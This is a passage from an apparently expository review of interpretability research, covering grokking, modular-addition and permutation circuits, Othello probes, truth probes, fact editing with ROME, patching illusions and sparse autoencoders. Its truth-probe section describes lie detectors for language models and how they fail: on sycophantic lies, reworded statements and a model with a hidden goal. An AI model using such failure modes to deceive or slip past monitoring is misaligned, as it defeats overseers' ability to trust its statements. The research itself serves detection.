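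Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to track the network through training. They calculated restricted loss using only those frequencies, to measure how well the rotation method worked at each point. They calculated excluded loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, to measure how much the network still relied on memory. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall, while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. The rotation method was forming, but the memorised answers still interfered with it. Over the next 4,600 epochs weight decay removed most of the memorised material, and the network suddenly began to answer unseen sums correctly.

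This is one of the best explanations of any anomaly in the field, because it replaces an unexplained jump with a gradual process that researchers can measure. But the measures require knowing the network's final frequencies, so researchers could not have used them to predict when the jump would come. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar restraint, but the million-step example from Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Weight decay may be necessary only in some set-ups or in shorter training runs.

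### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether similar networks always learn the same method. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed so that it could not respond to the input. Both learned the task perfectly, and both placed the numbers on circles.

The ordinary network used the rotation method, which the researchers called the Clock. The network with fixed attention instead averaged the two points to get the midpoint between them, then used the midpoint's direction. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies 15° clockwise from the 12. Doubling this gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The midpoint of 7 and 6 lies at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is again 30°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, which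 is why the method is called the Pizza.

The Clock must multiply its inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute. It also has a weakness that leads to a testable prediction. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is near the rim, at 0.97 of the radius, while the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 from the centre. For opposite numbers such as 9 and 3, it is at the centre and has no direction. The two methods therefore predict different scores:

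Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The score of the right answer should depend on the distance between a and b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the network with fixed attention but not in the ordinary one. When they isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. If they had tested only the Clock formula, they might have mistaken the 75% fit for decent confirmation that the network used the Clock method.

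They then varied the share of attention that could respond to the input. As this share rose, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher shares. Many networks followed neither method in its standard form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles at all, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The earlier account was correct for the networks it described but does not explain how transformers add in general.

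The Clock and the Pizza can also count as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined neurons in one of the original Pizza networks. A neuron with frequency 15 responds to numbers about four apart, since 59/15 is 3.93, so it roughly indicates the remainder after division by four. Other groups of neurons have other spacings, and together the groups single out one number. The Chinese remainder theorem describes the exact version of this. For example, 7 is the only number below 12 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. Clock networks showed the same pattern. The two methods combine a and b differently, but both can count as versions of one approximate remainder method.

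*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also supports the trigonometric account. It found the same identities in a very different kind of network, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### Shuffling five cards

The next dispute was harder to resolve because both sides were describing networks with the same design and training. The task was to combine two permutations, or shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing shuffle a and then shuffle b always has the same effect as some single shuffle, written ab. The network is given a and b and must output ab. Mathematicians call a set of operations that can be combined and undone in this way a group.

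Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network uses representations. A representation assigns each shuffle a matrix ρ, in such a way that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two shuffles. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by

score of c = trace of ρ(ab) · ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, c⁻¹ undoes ab completely and the trace is as large as it can be. In the representation that mattered most in their main network, the trace equals the number of cards that end up back where they started, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2. Rotations are the corresponding matrices for modular addition, so the Clock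 is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues' evidence looked strong. Traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. The matrices for ab could be recovered from the hidden layer, and removing the directions that encoded them ruined performance. They also found that networks trained from different random seeds learned different sets of representations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They plotted the inputs to single neurons and saw that each neuron's input took only a few distinct values. These values corresponded to cosets, which here are sets of shuffles with something in common, such as all those that move the card in position 1 to position 5.

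In a simplified version of their example, one neuron tests whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to an intermediate position, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for positions 1 to 5. The second shuffle moves a card from an intermediate position to position 5, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The contributions cancel if and only if the two intermediate positions match. If the first shuffle puts the card in position 2 but the second takes its card from position 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that moves the card in position 1 to position 5. If the two positions are swapped, the sum is −4 and the ReLU turns it into 0, the same output as a match, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests are enough to identify any shuffle.

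| | Representations | Cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | Store the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) | Take a few values, one for each coset |
| Hidden layer | Multiplies two matrices | Tests whether two numbers cancel |
| Replacing ReLU with absolute value | No reason to expect improvement | Should help, since no sign is lost |

Researchers cannot easily distinguish these accounts from the network's answers alone. In the card example, the number of cosets that ab and c share equals the number of cards they send to the same place, which is the trace plus one. Stander and colleagues therefore looked inside the networks and altered them. Across 228 networks, more than 99% of neurons were at least somewhat concentrated on cosets, and most were very strongly concentrated. Replacing ReLU with absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss, which the representation account does not predict.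 The researchers found no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for the simplest representation, a single number that records whether a shuffle is odd or even.

A plot in Power and colleagues' original paper on grokking had already shown the output weights for this task clustering by coset.

#### A proof as a test

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both teams had seen part of one structure. The main card representation has five evenly spaced vectors, and each shuffle's matrix only rearranges them. The networks build their neurons from pairs of these vectors. Such a neuron is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and takes the same value throughout a coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that the weights a neuron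 applies to one input have both properties if and only if they have this structure.

Chughtai and colleagues could not explain why networks learned one representation much more often than another of the same size, but the combined account can. The favoured representation needs a set of only 5 vectors, and so at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and at least 100 neurons.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each one into a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes. For each pair of shuffles, it calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network, then the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right. A good explanation should make this much faster than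 trying every input, because the idealised network's symmetry means that a single run covers all of them.

They trained 100 networks on the card task. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed 100% accuracy. The combined explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. Its guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. The representation account did not explain what the ReLUs do, so it could not produce a useful guarantee either.

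A guarantee of 0% does not prove an explanation false, since the calculation may be too pessimistic. In many of the networks without a guarantee, however, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons did not fit the combined account, for example because some pairs of vectors were missing. Leaving those networks out raised the average guarantee to 91.7%. But they had identified those networks by studying failures, so 50.4% is the fairer figure for how much of the task anyone understands.

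They also repeated the coset interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction. This was in effect a null control, and it showed that the interventions were weaker evidence than they had seemed. An intervention can refute an explanation if the result contradicts it, but a result that fits the explanation may also fit many wrong ones.

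### Whose disc is it?

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

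Nonlinear probes, which are themselves small networks, could read the board from the model's activations, but linear probes, which can use only weighted sums, did poorly. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's moves changed to match. The model seemed to track the board, but in a form that conflicted with the usual assumption that features are directions.

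*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reanalysed the same network with different labels, which marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
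| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the labels mattered. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal, in other words when m · t = 1. A linear probe can only compute a score such as

score = u·m + v·t + b

and call the disc black if the score is positive. The two black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their scores add up to 2b. The two white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and theirs also add up to 2b. The black scores cannot both be positive while the white scores are both negative. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, and so recover the colour.

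This also accounts for the 75% accuracy. Averaged over a whole game, about half of the squares are empty, and a linear probe can classify those correctly. It would get the colour of about half of the remaining squares right by chance, for a total near 75%.

The nonlinearity was therefore an artifact of the labels. The rules are the same for both players, so a model that predicts legal moves can use one set of computations for both if it represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white. The main claim, that the model tracks the board, still held and became easier to test. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner in the model's representation by adding a single direction to the activations. When they compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, they found 0.10 errors on average, against 0.12 for the earlier, more complicated method and 2.72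 with no edit.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested the claim on seven kinds of language model and also found support for it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes could read the board from one-layer models too, but those models did not use it to choose moves, whereas a four-layer model did.

One remaining anomaly is that, from about the middle of the game, the original model sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. This happens more often as the board fills up. Yet editing the model's internal board representation still changes its moves near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler circuit works alongside this representation, perhaps one that checks whether an empty square has certain neighbours, but they did not find it.

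### Eighty-five circuits for one function

The colour of an Othello disc can be worked out from whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player, using exclusive or (XOR), a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used XOR to find out how many explanations one network can have. Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

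They tried two common research strategies, one of which begins by looking for a circuit. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

The other strategy begins with an algorithm. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researcher looks for neurons that correspond to the steps of one algorithm, then uses activation patching to check that the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

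Increasing the hidden layers from two to five neurons each raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

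These counts probably overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count as two explanations. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so the tests are easy to pass. Still, researchers use the same tests on larger models, and two different algorithms passed the stricter of them perfectly. Selecting the simplest circuit also left more than one candidate.

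Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places. By this definition, the remainder account of addition is compatible with both the Clock and the Pizza because it is more abstract. The Clock and the Pizza are incompatible as accounts of one network, and researchers can tell which one applies by measuring how the scores depend on a − b. The XOR explanations are also incompatible, but the usual tests cannot distinguish between them.

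One response is to make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The guarantees for the card networks did something similar, because they had to put a bound on the effect of every difference between the idealised network and the real one.

Another response is to accept several explanations as long as each one predicts and controls the behaviour of interest. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But rival explanations of a network may agree only on the cases someone has tested. Both of Zhong and colleagues' networks added every pair of numbers correctly, so either formula would have predicted their answers. When the researchers cut the embeddings down to a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy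 fell to zero for certain distances between a and b, a pattern the Clock formula would not have predicted.

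## 2022 to 2024: Directions for truth and locations for facts

In 2022, two groups reported findings about large language models that seemed to have practical uses. One found a direction that appeared to represent truth, which might lead to a lie detector. The other traced facts to particular layers, which might let people correct those facts. Most of the measurements held up in later checks, but much of the interpretation did not. As with the XOR circuits, many other explanations would have passed the same tests.

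### Searching for truth without labels

A language model can write a false sentence even when its activations contain the right answer, for example when it imitates a common misconception. An ordinary probe could recover the answer, but it needs labelled examples, and people cannot label questions they cannot answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

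CCS turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activation from every "No" statement, so that a probe cannot succeed just by recognising the last word. It then trains a linear probe that gives the two statements probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimising

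loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term rewards it for being confident that one of the statements is false. For the question about cats, the loss works out as follows:

| p⁺ ("Yes" is true) | p⁻ ("No" is true) | First term | Second term | Loss |
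|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers with the same loss, so CCS sorts answers into two groups without indicating which group is true. For their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was the closest they came to testing a lie detector,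 but the evidence comes mainly from one model because the wrong answers did little to mislead most of the others.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question is. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question contains a number, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. Yet this probe wrongly answers "No" to "Are cats mammals?" and "Yes" to "Is 22 + 59 = 237?"

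They also proved that anyone can convert an imperfect probe into a probe for any other property without changing the loss. On the questions where the two should disagree, one replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. (This requires a slightly corrected loss, since the original favours low probabilities.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on film reviews with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy at telling good reviews from bad fell to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". Two standard methods that don't use consistency, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means, did the same.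 PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means sorts the data into clusters.

Real prompts are more likely to contain somebody's opinion than to end in "Banana". When the researchers inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies but classified other topics correctly. Farquhar and colleagues caution that their probes may not track anyone's beliefs. In the film experiment, a probe could predict Alice's opinion by registering whether the word after "Alice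 thinks it is" matches the word after "I think it is".

Consistency may not have contributed much to the original results. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' data.

The accuracy figures still stand, and activations do often contain the right answer, since a probe trained with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But consistency does not single out what a model knows. Adding more consistency conditions would probably not fix this, because representing what many people believe helps a model predict their text, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reduces distractions by normalising activations separately within clusters. This should help with distracting words such as "banana" and "shed", but it does not distinguish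 what the model knows from what Alice believes.

### Truth probes with labels

Most later detectors use labelled statements. Labels solve the problem only if the training data separate truth from everything that usually accompanies it.

Negation is a simple example. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. When "not" was added to the same kinds of statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. A probe that detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, and ignored the "not", would behave like this. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that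 success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe, although its threshold for success, any AUROC above 0.5, is lenient.

Researchers disagree about whether there is one truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for different tasks used largely unrelated directions and often failed on one another's tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. They also failed when the situation reversed the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on those reversed cases scored 0.28 on the five ordinary types, well below chance, but a probe trained on every type did well on all of them. A direction that separates truth from all the known kinds of lie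 therefore exists, but this does not show that it would catch a kind missing from the training data.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that truth probes became less accurate when statements were superficially reworded, whatever the model or type of probe. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that probes limited to two labels, true and false, often confidently applied one of them to statements that were neither. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes, which differed mainly in their training data, on models playing a character who says false things.

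*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes one way that training data can make a truth probe unreliable. If every training prompt calls for a correct answer, the probe may learn to detect either what is true or what the prompt calls for. It can then fail when a later prompt calls for a false answer, even though the activations still contain the truth. The labels cause this ambiguity, which is much like the one Farquhar and colleagues found in methods that use no labels.

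Probes can still be useful. According to the review of earlier work in *Telling FIBS* (2026), they have matched or beaten monitors that read only a model's text at several tasks, including detecting models that lie in response to unsafe requests. But they did not improve an automated auditor, and they were ineffective in a test on a model with a hidden goal. *Telling FIBS* responds with more expressive probes and more varied training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) instead favours separate probes for particular kinds of deception, which seems the safer conclusion from the evidence so far.

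### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

The second result of 2022 concerned the storage of facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, the version of activation patching that adds noise to "Space Needle" and then restores one clean activation at a time. For each activation they calculated

indirect effect = P("Seattle" with noise and the activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

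They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

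They tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer as a memory. The matrix receives a key, k, which stands for the subject, and returns a value, from which later layers get the answer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that k returns this value. In a simplified form, the output for any input x becomes

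new output = old output + (k·x / k·k) × (wanted value − old value for k)

For the Space Needle, x equals k, so the fraction is 1 and the new value fully replaces the old one. If the Colosseum's key is perpendicular to k, the fraction is 0 and the edit does not change its stored location, Rome. A key that partly overlaps with k gets part of the change. The full method adjusts the fraction so that the edit affects common inputs as little as possible.

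ROME worked well. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers rephrased the prompt. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. On average, edits to the middle layers generalised best, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation that tracing had located the facts.

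### Editing where the fact is not

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing finds where a fact is stored, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights. If it does, editing a given layer should work better for facts that tracing places there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation across facts between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

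Across all the layers they tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Tracing effects and edit success can both peak in the middle layers on average even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they scored edits on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects, and when they used other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and making the model recover them from noisy input. Recovering facts from noisy input closely resembles causal tracing and showed the strongest relationship,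 but even on that task tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the layer did.

Tracing had correctly pointed to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average. But Hase and colleagues concluded that it shows where information travels during a run, rather than where a change to the weights will alter the answer. They suggested that many layers could store a fact and that an edit to one can override the others. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, which made it doubtful that a successful edit could confirm where a fact was stored.

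Later results are mixed. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing and edit success correlated at 0.98 in one model but 0.33 in another, where edits worked in far more layers than tracing suggested. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that researchers working on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something, often report much better results from targeting traced components than from choosing components at random. It attributes this to the stability of feed-forward circuits during further training.

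Nobody knows where a normally trained model stores a given fact, so comparing two methods for locating it shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem with a testbed in which the researchers know which weights encode the knowledge.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offered a mechanism for the editing puzzle. They studied subspace patching, which for a single direction v of length 1 gives

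new activation = h + (v·h′ − v·h) × v

where h is the activation in the current run and h′ the activation from another input. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same.

Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Unit 1 varies with the input, but nothing reads it. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only unit 3 carries the signal. Suppose the current input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5:

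| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The diagonal between units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The reading along v is 1/√2 for the current input and 5/√2 for the other, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The readings differ because unit 1 differs between the inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to unit 2, which has never been active before. The output is 5, just as if the researcher had found the real signal, although unit 3 is still 1.

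Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-picking task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer as intended. In the feed-forward part of layer 8, DAS found a direction that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. This part of the layer has 3,072 hidden numbers and 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. When they removed the ineffective part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching all 3,072 hidden numbers slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers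 the wrong name.

They also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect. The result of this null control is damaging because a layer with random weights cannot have learned to represent the order of names.

A ROME edit to a fact does nearly the same thing as an intervention along one direction. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits with such interventions, and the imitations stopped working once they removed the ineffective part of the direction. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which explains how ROME could work in layers where tracing finds nothing. Such an edit still does its job of changing the model, but its success is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

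### Illusion or geometry?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They reran the name experiment and got about the same numbers, so the dispute is over how to interpret them.

Wu and colleagues first argue that even unit 3 in the toy network would fail the test. Removing the part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. But if the vector is rescaled to length 1, as they say Makelov and colleagues' code does, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. They write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example rescaling eliminates it. The illusory diagonal also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction in this network affects the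 output, so the example cannot settle whether the test is sound. Wu and colleagues are still right that activations normally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction may well include an ineffective part.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. The direction in layer 8 changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts the model's preference by almost half matters even if it rarely changes the answer. In the experiments on facts, they had used DAS to train each direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only force one memorised answer and would probably fail on any other fact. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop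 DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of a network's computation. The toy network can also be described as computing

x = x − x + x

On this description, the two diagonals of units 1 and 2 both carry the input, and their effects on the output cancel. The patch changes one diagonal, which reveals a signal that was already there. Both descriptions fit the toy network perfectly, and Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between them is arbitrary in that case. Wu and colleagues treat such hidden structure in real models as a discovery about how those models represent information.

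Makelov and colleagues think layer 8 of GPT-2 is more likely to be unused than to contain two signals that cancel exactly. They argue that if it did contain such a pair, so would every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate, whatever its weights. Components in language models often oppose each other, as the negative heads show, but exact cancellation in every such layer would be remarkable. Together with the random-weight control, this favours their reading of layer 8. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which all information at a token must pass through, and checking how other components write and read any direction found.

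More recent work tries to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that an intervention can push activations outside their normal range without affecting the conclusion, but can also switch on pathways that are inactive on normal inputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) deliberately adds such pathways to real models without changing their behaviour on the test prompts. Because the researchers then know which interventions give the right answer through the wrong mechanism, they can measure how well a proposed detector finds them.

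## 2023 to 2026: Sparse autoencoders and the features they report

Truth probes and fact editing both require the researcher to choose a concept first. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to remove that requirement, because a researcher could train one on a model's activations and then see which concepts appeared. SAEs soon became the most popular tool in mechanistic interpretability, but they also produced anomalies.

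### The objective

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of strengths a, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from those strengths:

a = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · a + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary item, and the b's are adjustable offsets. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the total strength. Developers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

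The dictionary has many more items than x has numbers, so there are countless ways to rebuild x exactly. The penalty is supposed to pick out the right one. If the model represents each input as a sum of a few features, the reconstruction with the lowest penalty should use those features.

The penalty also lowers the measured strength of features, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose x contains a single feature of strength s and the dictionary already has its exact direction. The loss is then (s − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 5 comes out as 4.5, and one of strength 0.4 comes out as 0.

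A related distortion, absorption, makes general features miss some of the cases they should cover. A model might represent the word "lion" with one feature for the word itself and another for starting with L, each with strength 1 and at right angles to the other. Two separate items would add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while one item pointing halfway between them would add only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore tends to fold "starts with L" into the "lion" item, and the general item does not activate on "lion", for no apparent reason.

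Newer designs limit the number of active items instead of their total strength. TopK keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some activations can use more items than others. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. These designs avoid most shrinkage, but absorption still reduces the number of active items by one.

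### Why the early results impressed people

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a way to undo superposition and break down the activity of neurons that respond to unrelated inputs into features that each have one meaning. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported the first success in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and a team at Anthropic published similar results within weeks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues review this work in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and mention features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers. In 2024 researchers scaled the method up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. When Anthropic amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

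Researchers had not specified bridges as something for the SAE to find, and the features had clear descriptions and affected the model's behaviour. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote the further hope that such a list would let people check that "a model will never lie".

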